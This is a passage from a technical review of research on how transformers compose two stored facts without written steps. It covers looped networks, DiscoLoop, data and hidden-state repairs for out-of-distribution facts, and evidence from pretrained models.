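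A network trained with a random number of passes, between two and eight for each batch, also reached 19 hops from the 12-hop data, and it could learn longer chains in training. It took more than 1.3 million steps to master chains of up to four hops, then at most about 8,000 steps for each further hop up to 19, so most of the training apparently went into learning to chain facts at all.

Too many passes made the answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. They measured the gap between the score of the correct entity and that of its closest rival. The gap grew with each pass up to a peak and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. Training with a random number of passes slowed the decline. They also tried stopping automatically once two successive passes gave nearly the same output. This often stopped the network too early, because its output can be stable while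 it is still uncertain, so they also required the network to be confident.

The results depended on the starting weights. In the reported networks, each block initially leaves its input unchanged. Of five runs of the same five-pass network with ordinary random starting weights, one gained nothing from extra passes, one improved steadily, and three improved to varying degrees but lost accuracy when they ran for too long. All the long-chain questions used ID facts, so these experiments don't show whether a looped network can follow a long chain of OOD facts.

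### A readable bridge that does not match its token

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a looped network can retrieve the right bridge and still fail. The two-network world they designed, which Zhang and Chen later adopted, is a harder test than the standard split because OOD entities are never bridges in training. The training data also had only two compositions per ID fact, instead of the usual 7.2.

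After 3,000 epochs, a plain looped network correctly answered 71.1% of unseen ID questions and 8.3% of OOD questions. Fu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the states after the first pass and found that all atomic facts were already correct, but only 8.8% of the training compositions were, compared with 100% after the second pass. The second pass was therefore computing most of the two-hop answers instead of passing on memorized ones.

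After the first pass, the state at r1 gave the correct bridge a probability of essentially 1 on both ID and OOD test questions, but its cosine similarity to the bridge's embedding was only 0.33 for ID questions and 0.27 for OOD questions. This is possible because the ranking step only compares how well the state matches each token. At a cosine of 0.3, about nine-tenths of the state's squared length lies in other directions, and all of that goes into the second pass.

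Fu and colleagues then changed this one state between the passes, without any further training:

new state = (1 − α) · state + α · embedding of the top-ranked token

With α = 0.1, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, ID and OOD accuracy both approached 100%. This is much stronger evidence than the cosine scores because the intervention changes only the form of the bridge, so the network already had everything else it needed to use the OOD facts as second hops.

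DiscoLoop builds this correction into the network. After each pass except the last, it computes

next input = h + α · norm( Σ p(v) · W[v] )

where h is the current state, p(v) is the probability that the ranking step gives token v, W[v] is that token's embedding, and "norm" rescales the sum. If the network is sure that the bridge is e402, the added part is simply the embedding of e402. The original state stays in place, so the network loses no other information.

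DiscoLoop reached nearly perfect accuracy on both ID and OOD questions, passing 80% on both soon after epoch 500. On English sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie", it answered about 95% of OOD questions correctly, while the plain looped network failed on them. In a three-hop version, DiscoLoop answered roughly 65% of OOD questions correctly, and the plain looped network almost none.

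Fu and colleagues also trained three language models with 440 million weights on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematics text. On seven standard benchmarks, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5, a plain loop averaged 49.3, and PonderLM, an earlier design that passes on only the embeddings, averaged 49.8. The differences are small and come from single runs, and the benchmarks don't isolate two-hop questions, so the results are weak evidence that the repair matters for ordinary language modeling.

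### The four test sets under weight sharing

In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested looped networks on all four kinds of question, with the standard split and φ = 7.2. They used both the GPT-2-style network and a design based on Meta's Llama models. They also trained both designs on natural-language facts from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts about real entities. From it they took the neighborhood of 100 well-connected people, which contains 14,995 entities and about 16,000 atomic facts.

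The last column of the table, calculated for this report, gives the Test-OO accuracy expected if OOD first hops and OOD second hops caused errors independently.

| Network and data | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO | Test-OO if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, symbols | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Llama, symbols | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| GPT, Wikidata5M | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
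| Llama, Wikidata5M | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Ordinary networks score near zero on Test-IO and Test-OO, so weight sharing makes a large difference. The Wikidata5M results are unlikely to come from guessing frequent answers, because Zhang and colleagues capped each answer at 20% of the questions with the same pair of relations. The exact scores are less certain, because elsewhere in the paper they report 80% on Test-OI and 60% on Test-OO for the looped network.

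Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the bridge comes to resemble its input form. They compared the states of entities and relations in two-hop questions with the states of the same entities and relations in the matching atomic facts. Layer 5 is the natural layer to examine because it has the same weights as layer 1 in the looped network.

| Cosine similarity | Standard | Looped |
|---|---|---|
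| Bridge: state after layer 4 and input embedding | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Second relation: state after layer 4 and input embedding | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Bridge: state after layer 5 and state after layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Second relation: state after layer 5 and state after layer 1 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

The bridge state is much closer to its embedding in the looped network than in Fu and colleagues' plain loop, where they measured 0.3. This fits the looped network's higher OOD accuracy. The second relation is further from its embedding than in the standard network, and the match appears only after layer 5, so the first layer of the second pass seems to do part of the conversion. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on Test-IO questions, whose second fact is OOD.

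These averages cover only matching pairs, so without the similarity between the states of different entities, we can't tell how well the second pass could distinguish e402 from other entities. The intervention by Fu and colleagues is better evidence that the match matters.

### Why Test-OO stays below 100%

All four networks scored lower on Test-OO than independent errors would predict, probably because the two kinds of OOD fact make each other's errors worse. An OOD first hop may produce a slightly less accurate bridge state, and an OOD second hop may need a more accurate one, since the network has only looked up that fact from a clean token. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they could by replacing the bridge state with the bridge entity's embedding, as Fu and colleagues did. If Test-OO accuracy then rose to the level of Test-IO, the form of the bridge state would explain the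 extra errors.

Zhang and colleagues trained looped networks of 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers, in which the upper half reuses the weights of the lower half. The 4-layer network trained unstably and reached only about 10% on Test-OO, while deeper networks learned sooner and scored higher. The researchers attribute the difference to the limited capacity of small networks. But deeper networks also have more layers per pass in which to retrieve the bridge and convert it, so the experiment doesn't show whether they did better because of more storage or more processing.

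They then tested whether a network without shared weights could get the same benefit. After each epoch of ordinary training, they trained the upper four layers of a standard network on all atomic facts, feeding the embeddings directly into layer 5. Accuracy on Test-IO rose to almost 100%, which supports the idea that the upper layers need to learn the facts in input form. But Test-OI accuracy fell from more than 80% under standard training to about 6%, and Test-OO accuracy reached only 4%.

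Zhang and colleagues suspected that learning the same facts in two formats had disrupted the bridge states, so they removed the atomic facts from ordinary training and taught them to the lower and upper halves separately. Test-IO accuracy stayed high, and accuracy rose to 25% on Test-OI and 15% on Test-OO. Two separately trained copies of the facts therefore solve most of the second-hop problem, but sharing weights makes the lower half's output more usable by the upper half.

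### Conditions for a working loop

Zhang and Chen found that even DiscoLoop can fail. They wrote the facts as short sentences with function words such as "is", used four layers per pass in the looped networks, and trained on two compositions per ID fact. A plain loop, an ordinary eight-layer transformer and DiscoLoop never answered more than 1.2% of OOD questions correctly. Zhang and Chen then designed Baton, a family of looped networks that carry the bridge from one pass to the next as an embedding in a separate slot. Trained only on answers, two of the three variants answered at least 98% of OOD questions correctly at their peak and kept nearly all of that accuracy afterward.

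From these successes and failures, they derived three conditions for OOD composition:

- Both hops run the computation that completes atomic facts.
- The bridge enters the second hop as its token embedding.
- The position that gives the answer cannot read an answer that the first pass has already produced.

An ordinary transformer violates the first condition because its two halves have different weights, and a plain loop violates the second. The third condition matters because, if the second pass can copy an answer from the first, training no longer exercises the lookup in the second pass. For OOD entities, atomic facts are the only training that lookup gets, so the second pass's ability to retrieve their facts can decay.

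Zhang and Chen think this is what happens in DiscoLoop, which adds the decoded answer back at the answer position. When they removed that addition and used the symbolic format of Fu and colleagues, DiscoLoop reached 97% and 100% accuracy in two runs. But Fu and colleagues had reported near-perfect accuracy in that format with the addition in place. For their English sentences, Fu and colleagues also used a learned gate that can reduce the addition at individual positions, so it is unclear how often the original design fails.

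Experiments on Baton support the conditions more directly. One variant violates the third condition because it can copy answers to atomic questions through a slot. Its OOD accuracy rose and then fell to between 6% and 56% by the end of training. When Zhang and Chen hid that slot, four runs ended at 44% to 95%. They also correctly predicted that Baton would fail if its slot held a hidden state instead of an embedding.

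They acknowledge that they derived the conditions partly from the failures the conditions explain. Their account of the plain loop also applies only to data with few compositions. With 7.2 or more compositions per ID fact, Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues got plain loops to compose OOD facts. The standard split also helps, because its training compositions use e402 as a bridge, which pushes the network to make the state for e402 usable.

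### The cost of training

Zhang and colleagues trained their looped network for 1,212,500 steps of 4,096 examples each, or about 15,800 passes through the training set. This took 87 hours on four Huawei accelerator chips. Their standard network ran for 3.5 million steps and 263 hours. Each step took about 0.26 seconds for the looped network and 0.27 for the standard one, so the looped run was shorter only because it had fewer steps. The standard network had not improved on Test-IO or Test-OO by the end, so these runs don't measure how much faster a loop reaches the same result.

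A plain two-pass loop learned OOD composition slowly in every study that trained one on the standard world. More passes may shorten training, as in the experiments by Kohli and colleagues, and so may a cleaner bridge, as in DiscoLoop.

### Other ways to return late states to early layers

Wang and colleagues also suggested giving transformers a separate memory that layers at different depths can read. They did not build one, and no one appears to have published a test of such a design on the two-hop task. Baton's slots are only a partial substitute, because they store the bridge entity but not the facts.

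A simpler approach is to reuse an ordinary network's early layers without retraining it. Venuto and Venuto cite an experiment in which Biran and colleagues copied a hidden state from a later layer of a pretrained model back into an earlier one and let the computation continue. This produced the correct answer to up to 66% of the two-hop questions the model had failed. For many of these questions, the early layers evidently held the needed facts, but the model had identified the bridge too late to use them. Because the experimenters choose which state to move, the experiment is more a diagnosis than a method a model could use on its own.

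### Comparison with written-out steps

If a network writes down the bridge, the second lookup receives e402 as an ordinary token, so no conversion is necessary. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*. (They are a different team from Yao, Du and colleagues, who studied longer chains. CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written-out steps.) An eight-layer GPT-2-style network in the standard world had to produce the bridge and then the answer for each training composition. It learned faster than a network trained on answers alone and was close to 100% accurate on questions made of two OOD facts.

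They also derive an upper limit on the OOD error, with one part for producing the bridge from the question and another for producing the answer once the bridge is there. Training on atomic facts and written steps teaches both, so both parts can be small. But an upper limit cannot prove that a network without written steps must fail. They attribute that failure to unseen pairs of relations in OOD questions. This doesn't fit a random split of the standard world, where nearly all of the 40,000 possible pairs occur among the 273,600 training compositions.

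For ID questions, the bridge was readable at layer 3 in the network trained on written steps, compared with layer 5 in the network trained without them. Yao, Ren and colleagues suggest that this leaves more layers for the second step. The benefit is probably modest, because once the network has written the bridge, it starts a new forward pass and has all eight layers available again.

Zhang and colleagues concede that their loop does not match this accuracy on Test-OO. But its training data need not name the bridge, whereas written steps require someone to add the bridge to every training composition. Like written steps, DiscoLoop and Baton give the second lookup an embedding of the bridge, but like the loop, they learn to produce it without labeled steps.

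In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, writing out the steps helped networks answer out-of-distribution (OOD) questions on some tasks but not all. It raised OOD accuracy on sorting three items from 18% to 92%. On another task, a network that wrote out its steps generalized to OOD questions within 3,000 training steps, while direct answering failed completely. On a third task, networks failed on OOD questions with or without written steps, even after the researchers tried several formats for the steps.

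## 2026: what upper layers learn from single facts, and a repair through the data

A looped network can use (e402, r31, e77) as a second hop because its upper layers are its lower layers run again. An ordinary network has separate upper layers, but training on this fact involves them too. Before turning to loops, Zhang and colleagues investigated what those layers learn from a fact that appears in training only on its own.

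Like the network that Ye and colleagues trained, theirs learned to answer Test-II and most Test-OI questions but not Test-IO or Test-OO. It could complete e402 r31 as a single fact, but it failed on every kind of question that needed this fact as the second step.

### Passing on an answer and working one out

When the network completes e402 r31, its lower layers can use both tokens. By layer 5, the state at r31 already represents e77, so layers 6 to 8 only have to turn that state into an output. Zhang and colleagues call this last step "mapping."

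In the two-hop question e17 r5 r31, the upper layers have to combine e402 with r31 to find e77. Training on the single fact never requires this step. The upper layers receive a state for e77 from every single fact that ends in e77, so they can't learn anything about e402 from these facts. They do learn to combine e402 with a relation from training compositions such as e17 r5 r9, but only for ID facts.

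This account is close to the storage explanation that Wang and colleagues gave in 2024, in which OOD facts are absent from the upper layers. Zhang and colleagues write that the failure does not come from missing knowledge, and the network as a whole does have the fact. But on both accounts, nothing in layers 6 to 8 leads from e402 and r31 to e77. The newer account adds a testable claim about what these layers do with a single fact.

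### Tests on the standard network

Zhang and colleagues used their entity-patching test to rule out the first hop. In that test, the upper layers could eventually use a bridge state taken from either an ID or an OOD fact, so the researchers concluded that the problem must be in the second hop.

The argument works well for Test-IO, where the first hop is an ID fact and the bridge state is as good as in Test-II. It is a little weaker for Test-OO, because accuracy on Test-OI never became perfect. The patching test also doesn't cover questions whose second hop is OOD, since every patched question came from the training compositions.

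Another of their measurements suggests the bridge states are well organized. They averaged the layer-5 states for each entity and compared all pairs of entities. Entities with more subjects, incoming relations or objects in common had more similar states, while sharing outgoing relations made almost no difference. But two random entities in this world have only 0.2 objects in common on average, so the results for high overlap come from a small fraction of the pairs.

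The linear-fit test examines the upper layers directly. For single facts, Zhang and colleagues recorded the state at the relation after some layer ℓ and the state at the same position after layer 8. They then looked for one matrix W that turns the earlier state into the later one for all facts:

state after layer 8 ≈ W · state after layer ℓ

They fitted W on some of the facts and tested it on the others. From layer 5 onward, the fit was nearly perfect. Because W also worked on the held-out facts, it can't be a list of individual facts. The upper layers must be treating all single facts in much the same way, as the mapping account predicts.

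Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two-hop questions with the state at r2. The fit was much worse at layer 5 and improved in later layers. They take this as a sign that the upper layers perform a nonlinear operation there, such as gathering information through attention.

A simpler explanation for the poor fit is that the state at r2 after layer 5 doesn't yet contain the bridge. Wang and colleagues had found that, in the finished network, this state doesn't depend on the head entity or the first relation. For e17 r5 r9, it therefore contains r9 but nothing about the bridge, e402. About 200 entities in the standard world have an r9 fact, so no function of this state alone, linear or nonlinear, could pick out the answer, e1204. To test whether the bridge and the relation combine nonlinearly, the researchers would have to give the matrix the states of both.

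Their attention-blocking test compares the two kinds of question more cleanly. For the single fact e402 r31, they stopped the r31 position from reading the e402 position in three consecutive layers at a time. Blocking the lower layers sharply reduced accuracy, but blocking layers 6 to 8 had a minor effect. Two-hop questions gave the reverse result, because the r2 position has to read the bridge in the last three layers.

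So the upper layers don't need to attend to e402 to complete a fact about it. This does not prove that they have no stored fact about it, because the network has an upper-layer copy of (e402, r9, e1204) for compositions, yet the lower layers can complete e402 r9 without it. For OOD facts, the evidence that the upper-layer copy is missing comes from the failure on Test-IO and from an attempt to supply it.

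### Training only the upper layers

If the upper layers lack practice at combining e402 with r31, then giving them that practice should repair the network. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the network that had already completed 3.5 million steps of standard training. They waited that long because the states for one entity have to be consistent before they can serve as training material. They then repeated the following steps over several rounds:

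1. Train the whole network on the usual data for a while, so that it keeps its existing abilities.
2. Run training compositions through it and collect the state after layer 5 for every entity, at the r1 position, and for every relation, at the r2 position.
3. For each OOD fact, feed the matching pair of states into layer 6, and train layers 6 to 8 to output the correct object.

For (e402, r31, e77), the pair is a state for e402 from a question such as e17 r5 r9 and a state for r31 from a composition whose second fact is another entity's r31 fact. The extra training contains no two-hop questions and no facts new to the network.

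Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO rose substantially. Zhang and colleagues list the extra training stages and computation as disadvantages of this method, but by their figures the additional training took only 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the standard run that must come first.

The improvement is not very surprising, because the extra examples train the network on the second half of the test question. They contain a pair of states for e402 and r31, which is exactly what layers 6 to 8 receive when the network answers e17 r5 r31. The experiment still shows that only the second half was missing. Separate upper layers have enough capacity for the OOD facts, and the lower layers already deliver the bridge and the relation in a usable form.

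The repair does not show whether the upper layers learned a general skill or just stored 2,000 more facts. Zhang and colleagues describe the aim as teaching these layers to reason over hidden states, but they trained on every OOD fact. If they had trained on only half, a general skill would have improved results on both halves, while stored facts would have improved only the trained half. Storage seems more likely, because He and colleagues found that even a looped network that had learned to compose OOD facts could not immediately use newly learned facts as second hops.

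### Moving single facts to the second-hop position

In October 2026, Venuto and Venuto repaired an ordinary transformer by changing only how the training data present single facts, without altering its design or manipulating its hidden states. Every atomic fact appears both in its usual form and with a meaningless placeholder token in front of it. The network doesn't have to predict the placeholder.

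The table shows what this does to the fact (e402, r31, e77).

| Input | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact, usual form | e402 | r31 | | e77 |
| Single fact, shifted form | placeholder | e402 | r31 | e77 |
| Two-hop question | e17 | r5 | r31 | e77 |

Venuto and Venuto shifted the fact to put it where it would be as a second hop. The shifted form has e402 in the second position, where the network forms the bridge when it answers a two-hop question, and r31 in the third, where such a question has its second relation.

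They trained the same eight-layer GPT-2-style design as Wang and colleagues, with a weaker weight decay of 0.03. Their main world has 200 entities and 20 relations, with a fact for every entity and relation, which makes 4,000 atomic facts, of which 200 are OOD. At φ = 12.6, the training set contains 47,880 compositions, all built from ID facts. The shifted copies add 4,000 examples, or about 7% of the total.

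With the usual training data, accuracy on questions made of two OOD facts stayed near zero. With the shifted copies, it rose late in training, as in grokking, and reached 100%, even though the network had never trained on a composition containing any of these facts. A world of this size has only about 200 such questions, but an increase from almost none correct to all correct is too large to be sampling noise.

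A simple shortcut can't explain the result either. In this world, a given head entity and second relation are compatible with 20 first relations, which mostly lead to different answers, so a network that ignored the first relation would rarely exceed 10% accuracy.

### Which parts of the new data matter

Venuto and Venuto removed parts of the training data one at a time, and repeated most of these runs in the standard world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. They also tried the identity examples that Lin and colleagues used, in which the network only has to repeat an entity. The table gives accuracy on questions that combine two OOD facts.

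| Training data | Small world | Standard world |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted copies of all facts | complete | rises late, still incomplete at the end |
| Shifted copies of OOD facts only | fails | fails |
| Shifted copies of all ID facts and some OOD facts | partial | fails |
| Shifted copies of all facts, no compositions | fails | not run |
| Identity examples, no compositions | zero | not run |

The most informative result is that shifted copies of the OOD facts alone were not enough. Every OOD fact appeared in the second-hop position, but the network still couldn't use it as a second hop. The ID facts also had to appear as shifted copies, even though the network could already use them in compositions.

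Without compositions, the network failed on ID questions as well. Evidently, a network has to learn to chain two facts from the compositions of ID facts, and the shifted form only extends that ability.

When only some OOD facts had shifted copies, accuracy in the small world was partial. The simplest explanation is that the network can use only the facts that had copies, so each fact would need its own exposure. If so, accuracy should roughly equal the share of OOD facts with shifted copies. Venuto and Venuto do not break down accuracy by fact, so a weaker improvement across all OOD facts could produce the same result.

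In the standard world, the same partial exposure gave no improvement. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the lower density of facts may be responsible, or that generalization is only delayed. Delay is plausible because even the network with shifted copies of every fact was still learning when training stopped. They expect that network to reach full accuracy with more steps, but they lacked the computing resources to check.

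The identity-bridge control also stayed at zero on ID questions. This is expected because identity examples work largely by linking the head entity directly to the answer. In the small world, every head has its own fact for every second relation, so the link would often conflict with a fact the network has to get right. Venuto and Venuto call the control a conceptual adaptation rather than an exact reproduction. They also ran it without any compositions, so the result doesn't show whether identity examples could help a network that has already learned to compose ID facts.

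### Why the shifted copies might work

The mapping account does not obviously predict this success. In the shifted example, e402 is still an ordinary input token. The lower layers could look up e402 r31 at the third position and pass the result, e77, upward, just as they do in the usual form. The upper layers would then learn nothing about e402, and the network would still fail.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shifted ID facts link the shifted OOD facts to composition. The training data contains ID facts both in compositions and in the shifted form, and it contains OOD facts in the shifted form too. They think this overlap pushes the network toward treating all shifted facts like second hops. They compare this to how OOD first hops came to resemble ID ones in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

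More specifically, the network may reuse a link that its upper layers already store. To answer compositions, these layers use a link from e402 and r9 to e1204 at the third position. The network could answer the shifted ID fact by holding e402 at the second position and using the same link. If it handles shifted facts in general this way, training on the shifted OOD fact will also create a link from e402 and r31 to e77 in the upper layers. Without the shifted ID facts, nothing pushes the network toward this method, and it fails.

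This conjecture has a weakness. The lower layers have to store all the single facts anyway, so using them for the shifted form would require no second copy of the OOD facts, and weight decay should, if anything, favor that solution. Something other than saving storage must then lead the network to use its upper layers. It may be the position itself, since GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to the input at each position.

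The attention-blocking test that Zhang and colleagues used could settle part of this. Here it would block attention from the r31 position to e402 in layers 6 to 8 while the network completes a shifted fact. A collapse in accuracy would mean the upper layers do the lookup, but if accuracy held up, the lower layers would be doing it and the repair would need a different explanation.

### How much of the blame falls on the architecture

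Wang and colleagues attributed the OOD failure to the transformer's non-recurrent design, which prevents layers from sharing memory. Venuto and Venuto conclude that the failure is not a fundamental limit of the architecture. Both can be right, since the design could cause the failure without making it unavoidable.

The two repairs show that an ordinary transformer can hold the solution. Zhang and colleagues showed that separately trained upper layers can learn the OOD facts, and Venuto and Venuto showed that a network can reach the solution from random starting weights when only its training data is changed. Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network needs a second copy of each fact and that standard training doesn't push it to make one. A repair that adds this pressure is compatible with their argument. The repairs contradict only a broader reading of the 2024 result, that ordinary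 transformers can't compose such facts.

The training data a network needs still depends on its architecture. Looped networks in the standard world learned to compose OOD facts that appeared only in the usual form. The ordinary network also needed every OOD fact in a special form, either as a pair of hidden states or behind a placeholder. The capacity measurements in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* also suggest that ordinary networks have to learn each fact twice, and the shifted copies may be how they learn it the second time. Nobody has measured whether the repaired network stores the OOD facts twice.

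The special form is much easier to add than compositions that use each OOD fact as a second hop. A placeholder can go in front of any fact, even if nobody knows which other facts it connects to, and the number of extra examples grows only with the number of facts. Longer chains might need another shifted copy for each additional hop, but Venuto and Venuto tested only two hops. They also acknowledge that their format may not transfer to ordinary language, where the second fact in a question has no fixed position.

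The result narrows a claim by Ye and colleagues, who had concluded that a network can use a fact as a second hop only if it was trained on compositions with the fact in that role. In the small world, training on the fact alone at the same position was enough, as long as ID facts also appeared there.

In November 2026, Zhang and Chen proposed that OOD composition depends on both hops running the computation that answers atomic facts, a condition that separate layers violate. The network trained on shifted copies has separate layers and still composes OOD facts, so the condition can't be necessary for every kind of training data. Their paper also repeats the explanation that the second hop needs its own copy of each fact. Its review of earlier work does not discuss the repair through the data, and their ordinary eight-layer network, which failed, was not trained on shifted copies.

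### What remains unverified

Venuto and Venuto designed their data around the two-stage circuit, but they did not check whether the trained network uses it. They report accuracy curves but no logit lens readings, patching or attention blocking. These tests matter because OOD accuracy can rise late without a readable bridge, as it did in the fake-grokked network that He and colleagues trained.

This doubt applies less to the hidden-state repair, because Zhang and colleagues chose which layers to train and what to feed them. But their published test of the upper layers used a network that had already learned to answer Test-II and Test-OI, so it shows what can be added to such a network, but not whether ordinary training would ever add it.

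No independent replication of the data repair appears to have been published by November 2026. The paper mentions no repeated runs, and recovery in the standard world is still partial. The simplest replication would be to train the standard-world network for several times as many steps and report all four test sets. Venuto and Venuto scored questions that combine two ID facts or two OOD facts, but not one of each, so an OOD score below 100% could reflect errors at either hop. Separate scores for Test-OI and Test-IO would help locate the errors.

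## 2024 to 2026: evidence from natural text and pretrained models

Venuto and Venuto warn that larger models may spread composition across parts of the network that are hard to tell apart. It is similarly uncertain whether most of the results described so far apply to models trained on natural text, because the networks trained only on generated facts. The looped networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on Wikidata5M text are an exception. Researchers have now found counterparts to some of the results in models trained on English text, though they rarely had equally tight control over the training data.

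### Adding inferred facts to real questions

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci tested whether a higher φ produces delayed generalization on real questions. They started from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where φ is about 0.5, and used GPT-4o and o1-mini to write more facts and questions in the same style. For comparison questions, which ask whether two places are in the same country, they increased the atomic facts from 120 to 1,000 and the inferred facts from 60 to 8,000, which raised φ to 8. For composition questions, such as one asking the nationality of a duke's father, they increased the atomic facts from 200 to 800 and the inferred facts from 100 to 5,000, which raised φ to 6.25. They then trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style network from scratch for up to 300,000 steps.

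| Model | Comparison | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the added data, OOD questions | 59% | 3% |
| Network with the added data, ID questions | 100% | 93% |
| Network with the added data, OOD questions | 96% | 7% |
| o1-mini | 88% | 32% |

The main claim of 95 to 100% accuracy therefore holds only for comparison. On composition, the network failed on out-of-distribution questions, as the standard network does. The contrast that Wang and colleagues found between the two tasks also appears with real names, which is probably the most useful result here.

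The experiment is weaker evidence about φ itself, because the additions raised φ for the comparison task sixteenfold but also enlarged the dataset from 180 examples to 9,000. Wang and colleagues had varied φ and the size of the world separately, which this design cannot do. Adding the same number of examples while keeping φ at 0.5 would have been a fairer control.

The test questions also closely resemble the added data. The comparison questions follow a narrow template, and the facts behind them cover only five countries. Because the answers are yes or no, 59% is not far above guessing. Some names also reveal the country. One test question mentions "Montreal Lake, Saskatchewan", and a network that has seen many Canadian place names could tell that the lake is in Canada without having stored any fact about it. More examples of the same template would help such a network regardless of φ.

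It is also unclear what the ID scores measure. One passage describes ID questions as combining known facts in unseen ways, and another describes them as reusing combinations from training. If the second description is right, the 93% on composition could include memorized answers. The published scores are from the best of three runs, although the runs differed by only a point or two. When trained on full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short triples, the network learned more slowly and improved little on OOD questions.

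### Two invented facts in a pretrained model

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models pretrained on real text (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) on invented facts about 693 couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 couples, the fine-tuning data also included questions about where a person's spouse was born, with and without written steps in the answer. For the other 243, the data included only the individual facts. Each question appeared in 30 wordings.

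All four models learned the single facts and combined them well when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance on the 243 couples when they had to answer directly. The researchers could measure prediction error in two of the models, and it was about the same as for randomly shuffled answers, so there was no sign of partial progress.

In the terms of the synthetic experiments, those 243 couples are a Test-OO set, and a standard network fails on Test-OO too. The conditions were also harder than in the standard world. Each spouse had one partner and one birth city, so φ was only 0.5 and no two routes led to the same bridge. The two open models trained for a single epoch without weight decay. A small network trained from scratch on such data would probably not have learned Test-II. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed ratio may have put too little pressure on the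 models to compose, so the failure is weaker evidence about pretrained models in general than it first seems.

They also tried to make Llama 3 store the second-hop facts in later layers, in case two-hop reasoning requires it. They taught the marriages to layers 0 to 12, the birth cities to layers 12 to 24 and the two-hop questions to the whole network. The error on unseen questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. This counts against the simplest version of the storage explanation, in which storing the facts in the right layers is enough for the model to combine them. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested later is unaffected, because layers 12 to 24 still learned about Hay from her name in the prompt, and never from a state in which the lower layers had just retrieved her.

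Another attempt added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the couples in the training questions, but not for the other couples.

### When one of the facts is natural

The result changed when the second fact came from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sets of about 20 facts that link invented people to real things, such as a woman whose favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked about the real thing without naming it, for instance who created her favorite language. Across 17 sets, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real-world ones. Without writing out intermediate steps, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that combined the two, or roughly 30% of those whose second fact it could recall.

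No web page mentions the invented woman, so the model cannot have memorized the combination. Balesni and colleagues call the result definitive evidence that language models can compose facts in a single pass. Accuracy was still only 20%, and it varied widely between question categories.

The synthetic experiments suggest why this mixture works. The invented fact is an OOD fact used as the first step, and the natural fact has probably served as a second step somewhere in the pretraining text. If so, the question is Test-OI, the only kind of OOD question that ordinary networks eventually learn. Balesni and colleagues didn't test a natural fact followed by an invented one, where the storage explanation predicts failure. The editing experiments in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* found the opposite pattern, though perhaps only because the models repeated the new text.

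Balesni and colleagues prefer a different explanation for the failure with two invented facts. In training, Hay is the output of one lookup and the input to another, and the model may represent it differently in each role. They concede that this doesn't explain why one natural fact is enough. Lin and colleagues, who introduced the identity examples, suggest that pretraining connects the two roles because models learn to copy and restate text. But composition still failed in the couples experiment, where the names were ordinary tokens that Llama 3 could presumably already copy, so a general copying skill does not seem to be enough.

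The model also had some success at composition when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. The researchers suspect that it then learns to predict Showing directly from Russ, because the two names occur close together. Accuracy fell to chance when facts about ten other couples separated the two facts. Real documents often state related facts side by side, so a model may answer a real two-hop question correctly more because of this proximity than because of composition.

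### Late bridges in pretrained models

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two-stage circuit in six pretrained models. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon. They dropped questions that a model could still answer with the song title or the first relation removed. This excludes questions a model can answer by guessing from fame or by linking the song directly to Yoko Ono, but not questions it has memorized along with their answers.

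To read a hidden state, they copied it into a separate prompt that led the model to describe an entity, and checked whether the description named Lennon. They looked for the bridge at the end of the song title and the answer at the end of the question. The table gives the average layer at which this first succeeded.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, question answered correctly | Bridge, question answered wrongly | Answer, question answered correctly |
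|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appeared in an earlier layer than the answer on average, as in the small synthetic networks. Biran and colleagues argue that many failures happen because the bridge appears too late for the layers that could use it. The layer averages support this only weakly. The bridge appeared later in wrong answers than in correct ones for four models and earlier for two, and the difference was two layers or more only in the LLaMA 3 models.

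The experiment that moved late states back to earlier layers is better evidence. It repaired up to 66% of the failed questions, but that figure is an upper limit because a question counts as repaired if any choice of layers works. A 32-layer network has almost 500 ways to move a state backward, and picking the right one requires already knowing the answer. Counting how often the same search produces a particular wrong answer would show how much of the 66% is luck.

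The result fits the storage explanation well. The models could recall both facts separately, so an upper-layer copy of the second fact must often have been missing or unusable. But nobody knows how often the second fact appeared as a second step in their training text, and that frequency was the variable that mattered in the synthetic experiments.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

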